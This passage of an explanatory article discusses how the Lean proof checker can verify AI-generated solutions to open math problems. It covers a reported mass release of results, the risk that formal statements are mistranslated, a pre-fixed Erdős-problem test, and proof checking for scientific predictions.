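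### Mathematics does not have to wait for data

A mathematical claim can avoid nearly all of these problems. Lean, a widely used proof checker, verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, even if nobody understands the argument. Leakage doesn't matter either, because a proof copied from a secret source is still valid.

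In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so about one in 11 led to a result. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, far below the $30,000 assumed for testing a theory of antibiotics.

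Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean defines a number divided by zero as zero, so a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking a statement is usually much easier than checking a long proof, though it requires someone who knows the subject.

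Organisers can settle this before the test by writing the formal statements themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and required AI systems to prove or disprove them in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four systems solved none. The list was fixed in advance, so the failures count as well as the successes.

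Proof checkers could also help with scientific theories. For the antibiotic theory, Lean could verify that the 1,770 predictions follow from the equations. This check would replace the separate system that derives the predictions from the text, but only an experiment can show whether bacteria grow at the predicted rates.
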